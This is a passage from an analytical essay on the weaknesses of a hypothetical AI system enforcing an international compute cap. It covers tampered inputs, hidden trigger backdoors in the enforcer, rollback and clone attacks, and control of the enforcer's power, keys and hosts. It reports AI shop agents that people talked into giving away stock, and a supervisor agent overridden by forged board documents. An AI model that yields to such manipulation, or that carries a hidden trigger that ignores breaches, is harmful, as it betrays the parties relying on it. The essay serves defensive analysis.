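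Those figures don't carry over directly to the compute cap. Telling whether a conversation is toxic is harder than telling whether 140 exceeds 100, so an enforcer with reliable totals would make few mistakes. But it will often have to infer the total from patterns of power use and inspectors' notes, which is closer to the filter's task. At the filter's error rates, it would miss nearly half of all breaches. If its misses were independent, A would get away with five breaches in a row only about 2 per cent of the time. But they probably wouldn't be, because a program that overlooks one way of hiding computation is likely to overlook it again.

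A is also well placed to find what the program overlooks. Jin and colleagues point out that because their filter has to be open source, a malicious company can study it and work out how to get past it. A's engineers likewise need the enforcer's complete program in order to approve it, so A can run a private copy and try millions of ways of disguising 140 units until one draws no penalty. A can then use the proof to confirm that the installed copy is identical, and so that the same trick will work against the real enforcer. B can search in the same way and ask for repairs, but any single weakness it misses is enough for A.

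A flaw may also be deliberate. Xie and colleagues studied relay services that pass messages between AI agents and the companies that supply their models. They describe an attack in which a malicious relay tampers with messages only after a chosen trigger, such as a keyword or a certain number of requests. An auditor who sends a limited set of test messages sees nothing wrong. An engineer from A could similarly make the enforcer ignore breaches after the meters report a particular sequence of digits. If the sequence were 64 bits long, testing every possibility at a billion a second would take more than 500 years.

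In ordinary source code, a careful reader might notice the instruction that looks for the trigger. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part of their relay down to 851 lines, partly so that people could audit it. They planted ten violations of its security rules and asked two commercial coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other found all ten. That is encouraging for short programs, but a state whose security depended on the review would not be satisfied with a reviewer that missed two violations in ten. Model weights can't be read in the same way, because they are billions of numbers and a tendency to ignore certain breaches may be spread across many of them. Building the model jointly would help, since each state could watch what the other contributed to the training data, but the final hash would not reveal anything that either of them had missed.

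Formal verification goes further than reading or testing the code. Engineers specify mathematically what a program must do, then prove that it does so in every case, and a computer checks the proof. The program can still fail if the requirements are wrong or incomplete, or if the operating system, disk, network or proof-checking tools do not behave as the engineers assumed.

Suppose the enforcer's specification defines a state's computing as the total for all chips registered in its name, and engineers prove that the program penalises every total above 100. A could still rent another 40 units from a company in a third country without breaking the rule as written, and both the proof and the hash would be correct.

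The states could reduce the risk by keeping the part that issues orders very small. The code to compare a total with 100, confiscate a deposit and cut the power might be only a few hundred lines long. Both sides could read it, prove it correct and perhaps run it on simple chips they had made together. But in an AI enforcer, the model would still have to produce the total, which includes deciding whether an odd pattern of power use, a gap in the register and an inspector's doubts add up to 140 units. Nobody knows how to write a full specification for that judgement, so A and B would have to rely on testing the model before they signed.

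## False or missing inputs

The model can only work out A's computing from what the power meters, the chip register and the inspectors report, however thoroughly A and B test it before they sign. Condition 3 requires those reports to be true. Any program that holds money and pays it out automatically has the same problem, because it needs information about whether the event that triggers payment has happened.

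### The oracle problem

An oracle is any source that gives an automated agreement information about the world outside the computer. Most automated agreements so far are smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) and move money when certain conditions hold. The oracle problem is that the blockchain can guarantee that the program runs correctly but cannot check what the oracle reports.

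Digital signatures solve part of this problem. A power meter can hold a secret key and use it to sign each reading with a code that nobody without the key could produce. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the code fits the reading. If A's operators change 140 to 100 on the way to the enforcer, the code no longer fits and the enforcer rejects the reading. But if A has rerouted some of the current, so that only 100 units' worth passes through the meter, the meter signs 100. That signature is valid, because it shows only which key signed the number and that nobody has altered the number since.

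*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the limit with a program that fetches New York's weather from a particular website. An oracle can ensure that the report came from that site, but not that the report is correct. The paper adds that a trustworthy source is often a strong proxy for trustworthy data. That is reasonable for weather reports, since a forecaster usually gains nothing from a false one. It reassures B much less, because the meters are inside A's buildings and A has a great deal to gain from a low reading.

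As with attestation, proof of who sent a reading depends on the key staying secret. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses AI chips that prove where they are by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server. The chip's owner can delay the reply but can't speed it up. But if the owner extracts the chip's key, another device near the server can sign the replies while the chip is elsewhere.

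### Four ways to mislead an enforcer

A can forge data by sending a reading that no sensor produced or by altering a real one in transit. Signatures prevent most forgery as long as the keys are safe.

A can withhold data by unplugging a meter or turning an inspector away. The enforcer can tell that a report is missing, but not why.

A can also leave the sensor alone and manipulate what it measures, for example by routing a cable around a power meter or slowing down the computers whenever inspectors are in the building. The readings are accurate and properly signed, but the enforcer draws the wrong conclusion from them.

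Finally, A can select. If it has ten data centres and hands over faultless records from nine, everything the enforcer receives is true but the total is too low. (True reports can also mislead because a rule's terms no longer fit the world, but that is a fault in the rule.)

Choosing sites at random is a good defence against A selecting what inspectors see. Suppose two of A's ten sites are breaking the rules and inspectors have time to visit five. If A picks the five, they find nothing. If the inspectors draw lots, they miss both offending sites about 22 per cent of the time, and two independent rounds miss both only about 5 per cent of the time. But this works only if the inspectors have a complete list of sites. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on finding secret data centres, because these may be hard to detect and the supply chain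 for AI chips is narrow. They also warn that advances in distributed training could let developers split one large training run across several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips each, so the list may have to include fairly small sites.

### Staged scenes

In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency platform that ran on smart contracts, without altering its code. The platform lent money against customers' holdings, which it valued at market prices. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he traded with himself to inflate the price of the platform's own token, then used his position in the token as collateral for loans that prosecutors say he never meant to repay.

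Suppose a program lends half the market value of any tokens pledged as collateral. Someone with tokens worth $1 million can borrow $500,000. If that person pushes the price up thirtyfold for an hour, the program will lend $15 million against the same tokens. Once the price falls back, the borrower can keep the loan and abandon the tokens, even though the program applied its rule correctly to a true market price throughout.

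The courts have had trouble deciding whether this was fraud. A jury convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud in April 2024. TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* reports that Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions on 23 May 2025. On the wire fraud charge, he reasoned that Eisenberg had not represented anything untrue, because the platform had automatically measured "the actual value of his collateral". Prosecutors appealed, arguing in a filing on 22 December 2025 that the platform's user guide did set terms for borrowers, and that people controlled the program and could pause it, as they did after the exploit.

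WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge assessed the trades on other platforms by their effect on the wider market and did not consider Mango's code relevant to them. He therefore did not hold that whatever code permits is legal. Still, the wire fraud ruling is a warning for A and B. If their agreement defines a breach as a meter reading above 100, A could bypass the meter and argue that it had neither exceeded the limit nor lied. They should define a breach by the computing A actually does and treat the readings only as evidence of it. Eisenberg gave back about $67 million of the money, but B could not expect to recover as much if A used a staged reading to gain a permanent lead in AI.

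A physical sensor can be even easier to manipulate. In April 2026 someone bet $119 on Polymarket that the temperature in Paris would pass the equivalent of 64°F on the 15th. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that the bettor made $21,398 after the weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport recorded a sudden spike. No other station in the area did. Weather enthusiasts suspected a lighter or a cordless hairdryer. France's national weather service told DL News that it had filed a tampering complaint, based partly on physical evidence found on one of its instruments. Nobody had proved tampering when these reports appeared. If someone used a hairdryer, the thermometer still correctly measured the air around it. Polymarket has since switched to a sensor at another Paris airport, so its bets on the city's temperature still depend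 on a single instrument.

Volkswagen designed diesel cars to give regulators misleading emissions readings. American regulators tested emissions in a laboratory by running cars on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised the test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full emissions controls. On the road it cut them back. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that the cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the software, and in 2017 the company pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties.

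Nobody had tampered with the regulators' instruments, so certifying them as unmodified would not have revealed the cheating. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by putting portable equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The software could cheat only because it could detect when a test was under way. A could cheat the same way if inspectors came by appointment, or if the enforcer's published program showed which hours it sampled. A might also disguise what its chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart think that inferring this from the chips' power consumption is likely to be difficult against a state with ample resources, though temporary access to the code might make it feasible.

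### AI agents and false documents

An ordinary smart contract takes in numbers. An AI enforcer would also read inspectors' notes, letters from ministries and explanations of why a meter failed, so people could mislead it the way they mislead officials. Some light-hearted trials in 2025 showed how this can happen.

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a version of the Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. Staff talked it into giving discounts and free goods, and it lost money. Later that year the *Wall Street Journal* put a similar agent in charge of a vending machine in its newsroom. Reporters persuaded it to give away nearly all its stock, including a games console, and the business ended more than $1,000 in the red. Andon Labs added a second AI agent to supervise the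 first. The reporters then produced false company documents that appeared to show the board suspending the supervisor's authority, and the giveaways resumed.

Nobody had altered either model, and an attestation would have confirmed this throughout. These were 2025 systems running a snack business, and Anthropic's own shop did better in a second phase with newer models, although staff could still mislead it at times. Current models are much more capable, so the trials are a poor guide to how often an enforcer built today would fall for a forgery, but they are better evidence of what kind of protection it needs. An agent that has only a document to go on must judge whether it is plausible, and a skilled forger can make it very plausible. If the enforcer accepted orders only with the signatures of both A and B, a forged board resolution would fail however convincing it looked. Signatures would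 not help against a false report from a real inspector whom A had bribed.

### Several sensors

The usual answer to unreliable sources is to have more of them. Suppose five sensors measure A's computing, the enforcer believes whatever at least three report, and A has a one-in-ten chance of corrupting each. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the probability that A controls a majority is

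10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 per cent. With one sensor it would be 10 per cent, so four more reduce the risk more than elevenfold.

If all five sensors come from one supplier, and A has a one-in-ten chance of corrupting the supplier, the risk is 10 per cent again. Even a little dependence raises the risk substantially. If the sensors are independent apart from a 2 per cent chance that A has got into firmware they share, A controls a majority of them about 2.8 per cent of the time, mostly because of the firmware. Beyond a certain point, B gains more from adding a different kind of sensor than from adding another of the same kind.

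A would also target the three sensors that are easiest to corrupt, whereas the calculation assumes that corruption is random. It would probably get better at corrupting them as it learned how they worked. The compute-cap agreement has an advantage here because its meters, register and inspectors fail in different ways. To hide 40 units, A would have to bypass the meters, keep the extra chips off the register and fool the inspectors. A simple majority vote would waste this advantage, because the register may be the only source that could reveal a particular fraud. The enforcer should treat disagreement between the sources as a reason to investigate.

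People who work inside the data centres are another independent source. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note that they have strong precedent and can help verify a wide range of claims. Such programmes can also look like spying. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes an American offer of up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme, which led Iran to complain to the UN's inspectors about the confidentiality of their work. A large reward also gives people a reason to invent claims, and B could pay someone to do so.

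### False alarms

B could instead ask the enforcer to act whenever any one of five sensors reports a breach. To hide a breach, A would then have to corrupt all five, which at the earlier odds would succeed once in 100,000 attempts. But if each sensor gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of weeks, at least one of the five will do so in about 23 per cent of weeks, and each time the enforcer would wrongly act against A.

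A single fairly accurate sensor can also produce mostly false alarms, because breaches are rare. Suppose A breaches the cap in 1 per cent of periods, and the sensor is wrong 5 per cent of the time whether or not there is a breach. Over 10,000 periods, the sensor catches 95 of the 100 breaches and raises 495 false alarms in the other 9,900 periods. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, so an enforcer that confiscated the deposit at every alarm would be wrong about 84 per cent of the time.

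Requiring two independent sensors to agree reduces false alarms to about 25 and real ones to about 90, so nearly four alarms in five are now real. But the enforcer also misses about 10 per cent of breaches instead of 5.

A can also make people stop believing the sensor, even if it still detects breaches. Suppose A runs harmless workloads that look like forbidden ones, doubling the number of false alarms to 990. Fewer than 9 per cent of alarms are then real. Inspectors repeatedly visit A's sites and find nothing, and A's diplomats complain, with some justification, that the system is broken. B may well agree to raise the threshold for an alarm, and A can then start a real breach just below the new threshold.

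B can abuse alarms too. If B could make A's meters read 140 when A was running 90, B might get the enforcer to confiscate A's deposit and shut down a data centre. So A also needs assurance that the inputs are true, and it will want an appeal before any severe penalty, although an appeal also gives A more time if it is guilty.

### The silence dilemma

When a sensor stops reporting, the enforcer needs a rule for how to treat the missing data. If it assumes compliance, A can switch off the meter whenever it wants to exceed the cap. If it assumes a breach, A can lose its deposit over an accidental failure, such as a blown fuse.

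Meters would often fail by accident. If each meter fails in 2 per cent of weeks and A has 50 meters, an average of one fails every week. But silence would also be evidence of cheating. Suppose a single meter fails by accident in 2 per cent of the weeks without a breach, and A breaches in 1 per cent of weeks and silences the meter every time. Then about a third of the silent weeks conceal a breach. That is too many to ignore, but a penalty for every silent week would be undeserved about two thirds of the time.

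The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, has faced the problem of missing data in Iran since 2021. That February, Iran stopped applying voluntary measures in its 2015 nuclear deal. It let the agency's extra cameras keep running, but the recordings were to stay in Iran under seal. The agency hoped to use them if Iran returned to the deal. In June, an incident at a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts destroyed one of four cameras. Business Recorder reported that Iran later showed inspectors all four, but the destroyed camera's storage device was missing. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said he doubted the footage had simply vanished.

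Replacing a camera does not recover what went unrecorded in the meantime. IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) acknowledged that the Karaj workshop might have made parts before replacement cameras arrived in December 2021. The report followed Iran's announcement that it was ending the use of the extra monitoring equipment, including 27 cameras. The agency thought it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the equipment was back within three to four weeks, but it thought a longer gap would require much stricter measures. Likewise, if A trained a powerful model while its meters were off, switching them on again would not reveal the model.

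In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since. A year later the IAEA (2026) told its board that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the nuclear material at those sites, meaning it no longer had an unbroken account of where the material was. The material included about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which Grossi has said could be enough for as many as ten bombs. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month, so by mid-November 2026 it had missed about 17 checks in a row.

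The parties disagree about whose fault this is. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that at a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that no technical reason prevented access. Iran's ambassador answered that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Iran has also told the agency that talks about monitoring can't proceed while the United States threatens further attacks. Each side is partly right, because the bombing interrupted the inspections and Iran has kept inspectors away from the bombed sites ever since.

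A fixed rule would have handled this badly. If silence had counted as compliance, Iran could have moved the uranium unobserved for 17 months without penalty. The states that bombed Iran could have triggered a penalty against it if silence had counted as a breach. B could similarly destroy A's meters, or the network that carries their readings, and then claim that A had gone silent.

The data that still arrives can also be misleadingly favourable. In the latest quarter, the IAEA's only inspections in Iran were at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, which was undamaged by the bombing and runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent. Those inspections may have been flawless, and an enforcer that judged Iran only on the reports it received would have rated it fully compliant.

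### Graded responses and inspection on demand

A and B could make the penalty for a site's silence grow with its length. For example, the enforcer could charge A a thousandth of its deposit on the first silent day and double the charge each day after that. A two-day fault would then cost A 0.3 per cent of its deposit, while a ten-day silence would cost all of it. A could avoid the larger charges by splitting its silence into many short gaps, since a hundred separate one-day silences would cost only a tenth of the deposit, so the enforcer should also track the total number of silent days each year. Paying the charges into a neutral fund would remove B's financial motive for sabotaging the meters, though B might still do it to weaken A.

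How much missing meter data the states can tolerate depends on what A could do while its meters are off. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of accounting in which verifiers confirm as much of a data centre's activity as they can, then show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. The same reasoning applies to gaps in the meter data. If A owns chips capable of 140 units and its meters are off for 5 per cent of the year, it can exceed its allowance by at most 40 × 0.05, or 2 units, averaged over the year. B could probably accept that, or the enforcer could deduct it from A's allowance in advance. But the bound depends on knowing how many chips A has. If A has kept a thousand units' worth off the register, the bound is far too low.

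Independent sensors shorten the gaps, but they often measure something slightly different from what needs checking. Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* notes that satellite images reveal damage at Iran's three main enrichment facilities and its centrifuge manufacturing plant. Iran can't switch the satellites off, but their images don't establish where the enriched uranium is now. Similarly, satellite images of A's data centre would show the roof and the cooling equipment but not what the chips were computing.

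The remaining option is inspection on demand, which is the best way to tell a blown fuse from a deliberately blinded meter. It also helps with false alarms, because the enforcer can withhold the penalty until an inspector has checked. Inspectors have to arrive quickly, while there is still evidence to find. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that day. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

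Inspectors also need the host's permission on the day they arrive, even if the host promised access years earlier. A and B could agree that refusing entry for more than 72 hours is itself a breach. A could hardly blame a refusal on equipment failure, but it could still say, as Iran does, that it will admit inspectors once the other side stops threatening it.

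## The power, networks, hosts and keys an enforcer depends on

Like the inspectors, the enforcer in the compute-cap agreement depends on others' permission to work. Condition 4 requires it to stay running and connected, but other people control nearly everything it needs for that, including the building that houses its machines, the grid that powers them and the cables that carry its orders.

| What the enforcer needs | Who could withhold it | What that would achieve |
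|---|---|---|
| Electricity | The state that hosts the machine, or its grid company | The enforcer stops, and no new orders go out |
| Replacement chips | The chip maker, or the government it answers to | Nothing at first, but the enforcer stops for good when its machines wear out |
| Communication | Whoever controls the cables, or can reach them with a saw | Reports don't arrive, or orders reach the bank and the circuit breakers too late |
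| A correct clock | The operator of the host machine | Deadlines expire later than they should |
| Signing keys | Whoever holds the only copy | The bank can't recognise a genuine order, so it should refuse them all |
| Recognition | The bank, the power engineers, and A's courts and government | The enforcer issues valid orders and nobody carries them out |

A treaty could put the enforcer's building under foreign guard, as states do with embassies. Harack and colleagues point out that the host can still take such a building by force. The host can also decide which equipment and staff may enter, so A could disable the enforcer without force by refusing a visa to the technician who replaces its power supplies.

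Many of the agreement's rules depend on the enforcer's clock. For example, the doubling charge for silent meters takes A's whole deposit after ten days. If A makes the clock run at half speed, the enforcer counts five days in that time, and A loses 3.1 per cent of the deposit. The enforcer could check its clock against signed time signals from several countries, but only if A lets them through.

If the enforcer's chip holds the only copy of its signing key, the key is lost when the chip burns out, but anyone who keeps a backup can impersonate the enforcer. The states could split the backup into three shares, held by A, B and a neutral body, so that any two can restore the key. A alone could then neither forge an order nor block a repair, but A and the neutral body together could do both. Harack and colleagues describe a similar choice for systems that would license AI chips to run. If A controls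 the licences, it can leave the agreement and keep using its chips, but if B controls them, it can switch off A's chips whenever it likes.

### Switching off and delaying

A can bypass an unmodified enforcer by cutting its power. B would notice at the next morning's check, so this helps A only if A faces no penalty while the enforcer is off. The states could instruct the bank to pay A's deposit into a neutral fund after 30 days without a signed all-clear. But B could then make A lose its deposit by cutting a cable, so the silence dilemma that applies to the meters also applies to the enforcer.

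Some sensible precautions would also create ways to shut the enforcer down. Harack and colleagues suggest that each state might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in a neutral data centre to protect its secrets. If the enforcer ran there, either state could use that right to stop it.

Delay is less conspicuous. Suppose A needs 60 days at 140 units to train a model that would give it a permanent lead. The enforcer needs 14 days of readings to be confident of a breach, inspectors take 3 days to confirm it, an appeal takes 30 and the order takes 1, for a total of 48 days. If A can arrange a two-week power failure during this process, the order arrives on day 62, two days after A has finished training, even though the enforcer has applied every rule correctly.

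B should therefore compare the slowest possible run of the whole procedure with the shortest time in which A could gain something irreversible. Cutting the power before hearing the appeal also helps, because A can make up lost computing time after a false alarm, but B can't undo A's lead.

### Rollback

Rollback means restoring the enforcer to an earlier saved state, so that it loses everything it has recorded since. The enforcer has to keep its records on a disk because its protected memory is erased whenever the machine stops. Encryption and signatures prevent A from reading or editing the disk. But A can copy the whole disk in March and put the copy back in June. Everything on it will be genuine but out of date.

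Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Rollbaccine*, point out that if an attacker crashes the machine and then restores an older copy of its disk, the restarted program can't tell that disk from one left by an ordinary crash. In their example, a program blocks an account after too many wrong passwords, but an attacker can keep guessing forever by repeatedly restoring the disk to its state before the last few guesses.

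Suppose the penalty under the compute-cap agreement is a warning for a first breach and loss of the deposit for a second. A exceeds the cap for a week, receives its warning, crashes the machine and restores a copy of the disk made before the breach. In the restored records, the missing week looks like downtime, so the enforcer will count A's next breach as its first. B's check won't reveal this, because the measurement doesn't include the records and so the hash still matches.

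The usual defence is a hardware counter that can only go up. The program increases the counter when it saves its records and writes the new number into the file. After a restart it rejects any file with an old number, which is how the design in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) keeps out stale data. On Intel's SGX, an older kind of trusted execution environment, a program could increase these counters at most 20 times a second, and frequent use wore them out, according to *Trust Management as a Service* (2020). The machine may also fail after the counter goes up but before the program finishes saving. The numbers then disagree although nobody has cheated, and *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) warns that the program might falsely accuse an honest host. A could lose its deposit because of such a false accusation.

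Detecting a rollback also doesn't bring the records back. Chu and colleagues note that a program which only detects rollbacks will refuse to run on old data, so the attacker shuts it down instead of deceiving it. A might be content with a shutdown. Recovery is possible only if another machine still has the missing data, so their system keeps copies of the program's data on other machines. This slowed most of their tests by no more than 19 per cent, which would easily be acceptable for an enforcer. B could add a simple safeguard by collecting a signed, numbered summary of the enforcer's records every morning. If summary 212 arrived twice with different contents, B would know that someone had restored an old disk.

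### Rival copies

A host can also run more than one copy of the approved program at once, divide the users between the copies, and show each group a different state. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) explains that SGX gives a program's owner no way to control how many copies the host starts on one machine. The paper examines 72 applications and finds that their developers seem to have largely dismissed this danger.

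Suppose A has ten data centres running 14 units each. Five report to a copy of the enforcer in the north and five to a copy in the south. A files a maintenance notice with each copy to explain why the other five sites aren't reporting. Each copy counts 70 units and finds no breach, although A is running 140. The meter readings are true and properly signed, and both copies pass attestation because both are the approved program. B could expose the fraud by comparing the two copies' records, but it first has to find out that there are two copies. One remedy is the rule in *Trust Management as a Service*, which allows only one running instance for each public key.

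If A can persuade the people who carry out the enforcer's orders to obey something else, it doesn't need a second copy. A could announce that the enforcer was faulty and appoint a replacement, and A's banks and power engineers could obey the replacement. The original would keep running with the right hash, but its orders would have no effect.

### The DAO

Blockchain operators have overridden programs without changing their code. In 2016 The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, raised $150 million. Three months after its launch, an attacker exploited a bug in the contract and stole $50 million, according to Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024). Friendly hackers recovered part of the money by, in effect, stealing it back.

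On 20 July most of the network's operators switched to a new version of Ethereum's software with a one-off exception to its rules. The exception moved about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, into a contract that paid refunds to The DAO's investors. Ethereum's founder reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) that roughly 85 per cent of miners, the operators who added new transactions to the ledger, were working on the new version. Everyone else's transactions stood, and the operators did not restore an earlier state of the network, although Fortune (2016) called the change a full rollback of the malicious transactions. The exception moved the money without changing The DAO's code, whose hash was the same before and after.

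Many users thought this was right. Investors had lost their savings to a programming mistake, and the theft threatened Ethereum itself. *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (2021) notes that the price of ether fell by more than 35 per cent. Ethereum also planned to give people voting power in proportion to the coins they held, which would have made someone with 5 per cent of all ether extremely influential. In the vote among holders, 87.28 per cent supported the change, according to *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019).

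Opponents also had a serious case. Ethereum Classic (2016), the group that kept the old ledger going, argued in its declaration of independence that people had joined a network whose programs were supposed to run without interference. It said that if a majority could cancel one transaction, no transaction was final. The group also called the vote unrepresentative. Turnout was only 4.5 per cent, according to Buterin, as cited by Golstein (2017) in *Vitalik Buterin*, so about 4 per cent of the eligible vote backed the change. Arvicco (2016), in *Code is Law and the Quest for Justice*, denied that the objectors supported thieves and said they objected because the change had imposed an invalid state on the ledger. The Ethereum Foundation had doubts too, and before the change Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote on its blog that "no decision is the right one".

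The objectors kept the ledger whose rules had never been broken, but the altered ledger kept the name Ethereum. Bitcoin Magazine (2016) soon reported that well over 90 per cent of the network's computing power had moved to the altered ledger. Both ledgers contained the same DAO contract with the same hash, but they recorded different owners for the money. The code couldn't determine which ledger exchanges and shops would honour, so anyone who wanted to know had to look at what people were doing.

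### Sui and Cetus

On 22 May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack* reports that the attacker moved roughly $61 million to Ethereum before Sui's validators, the operators who run its network, halted the attacker's address and froze the other $162 million.

Only the hackers' keys could normally move that money. Cetus asked for an upgrade to the network's software that would let a specified address make one transaction from each of the hackers' two accounts. The Sui Foundation, which supports the network, organised a vote weighted by the coins that validators held or represented, and excluded its own coins. Validators with 90.9 per cent of the stake voted yes, and the vote ended after two days instead of seven. The money went to a wallet that required four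 of six keys, with Cetus, the foundation and an auditor holding two each, so no single body could spend the money or block its return. The same arrangement would be reasonable for A, B and a neutral body.

The case for the override was that it returned stolen money to its owners through a public vote, using an exception too narrow for anyone to reuse. The objection is that validators who can freeze a thief's account can freeze anyone's, and that a key protects money only while they choose to honour it. Jakobson wrote in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that the vote brought back memories of the DAO dispute. The Defiant's *Ethereans Reject DAO-Style Hard Fork* describes a Twitter poll Buterin ran after that dispute, in which most respondents said that no sum would justify another such intervention on Ethereum.

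Both overrides may well have been right. The operators mostly had no stake in the theft and were acting against an outsider. But in the compute-cap agreement, A operates much of what the enforcer depends on and is also the party that would want to override it.

### Copies in many places

Finnveden and colleagues argue that redundancy would address much of this. Because anyone can copy software, an institution could keep its information, its AI systems and whatever it needs for recovery in many places, and replace any site it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or action by intelligent agents could then destroy it.

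Running copies of the enforcer at several sites protects it well against accidents. If fire or flood destroys 1 per cent of sites a year, independently, the chance of three sites all being destroyed in the same year is one in a million. Copies also protect against a local attack. If the enforcer runs in A, in B and in a neutral country, A can't stop it by switching off the machine in A.

B has to worry about deliberate interference, which is harder to rule out. Buterin, in *The Meaning of Decentralization* (2017), warns that systems with many parts can still fail all at once. He imagines a government seizing all the miners in its country, which make up 70 per cent of a blockchain's total, and someone bribing or forcing a hardware maker to build in a way to shut down its machines. The Ritual engineer makes a similar point in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless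 TEEs* about networks that anyone may join but whose machines all run in one company's data centres. The number of independent hosts therefore matters more than the number of copies. If 70 of the enforcer's 100 copies were in A, and the bank acted only on orders from a majority, A could block every order by switching off those 70.

Identical copies of an enforcer also share every flaw. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge this kind of risk when they name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about whether anyone could destroy a dominant institution. Buterin recommends several competing versions of the software, written by different teams. Doing this for an enforcer would require approving several programs and checking several hashes, and the versions might reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

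Even identical copies can disagree if they have received different information. Suppose someone cuts the cables between the three sites just as A's meters begin to report 140 units. The copy in A receives the readings and orders a penalty, while the copies in B and the neutral country receive nothing. If the bank requires two matching orders, A escapes the penalty, but if one order is enough, B can get A punished by deceiving the copy in B. Adding copies doesn't remove this choice, because there is only one deposit and the bank can't obey two contradictory orders about it. Even a perfect copy of the enforcer's program, stored in an Antarctic vault, has no authority over the deposit unless the bank accepts it as the enforcer.

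Each host has less power over the enforcer if there are several. Harack and colleagues propose neutral data centres in several countries, so that no host could extract concessions by threatening a shutdown. A would then have to win over or coerce several governments at once, and B would be more likely to find out.

### Moving to new machines

Hardware wears out, so an enforcer meant to last must move to new machines. If A and B want their agreement to run for 50 years and replace the machines every five, they need about ten moves. If each move has a 98 per cent chance of being carried out honestly, there is only about an 82 per cent chance that all ten will be.

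Protections against rollback make it harder to move an enforcer to another machine. Each counter is tied to one machine, and trusted hardware is designed to prevent a program from stopping there and resuming elsewhere with the same counter. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) points out that counters alone can't prevent rollback if they aren't migrated too. Its design transfers the counter's value to the new machine and ends the process if the value doesn't load correctly.

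Whoever runs the move has considerable leverage, because they choose the date, the new machines and the saved records to load, and are supposed to shut down the old copy afterwards. If A is in charge, it can postpone the move until the old machines fail, load last year's records, or leave the old copy running as a competing enforcer. A new generation of processors may also require recompiling the program, which changes its hash. B would then have to approve software that has, strictly speaking, been modified, and either state could withhold its approval to get something else it wanted.

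Replacing one copy at a time, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest for sites that suffer damage, limits this leverage. The other copies keep the records and can supply them to the new machine, so a dishonest migration corrupts only one copy. The states still need a supplier for the new machines. If the only suitable chips come from a company that A can order not to sell, A can wait for the existing machines to fail. A and B could buy 50 years of spares when they sign, but B might lose the ability to trust the chips' attestations long before the spares ran out. Researchers have already extracted the root secret from one early generation of AMD's processors.

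## The means of punishing or withholding

Suppose the enforcer is running and connected, and correctly orders a penalty against A. Condition 5 is that its orders have enough effect. A has to expect to lose more from a breach than it would gain, so the threat of a penalty deters A if

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that A actually suffers the penalty after a breach, *L* is the size of the penalty and *G* is what A gains from the breach.

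Let *L* be 150 and *G* be 80, in billions of dollars or any other unit A cares about. If *p* is 0.6, A expects to lose 90 by cheating, so it stays under the cap. If *p* is 0.5, A expects to lose 75, which is less than the 80 it would gain, so it does better by cheating. The enforcer's program and its hash are the same in both cases.

For A to suffer the penalty, the enforcer has to detect the breach and issue the right order, and someone has to carry the order out. If the chances of these three steps are 0.9, 0.95 and 0.7, *p* is about 0.6. Suppose the bank that holds A's deposit gets a new director who is friendly to A, and the chance that the bank obeys falls from 0.7 to 0.58. Then *p* falls to about 0.5. Better software could raise the chance of a right order from 0.95 to 1, but *p* would still be only about 0.52, and A needs to believe it is above 0.53 to be deterred.

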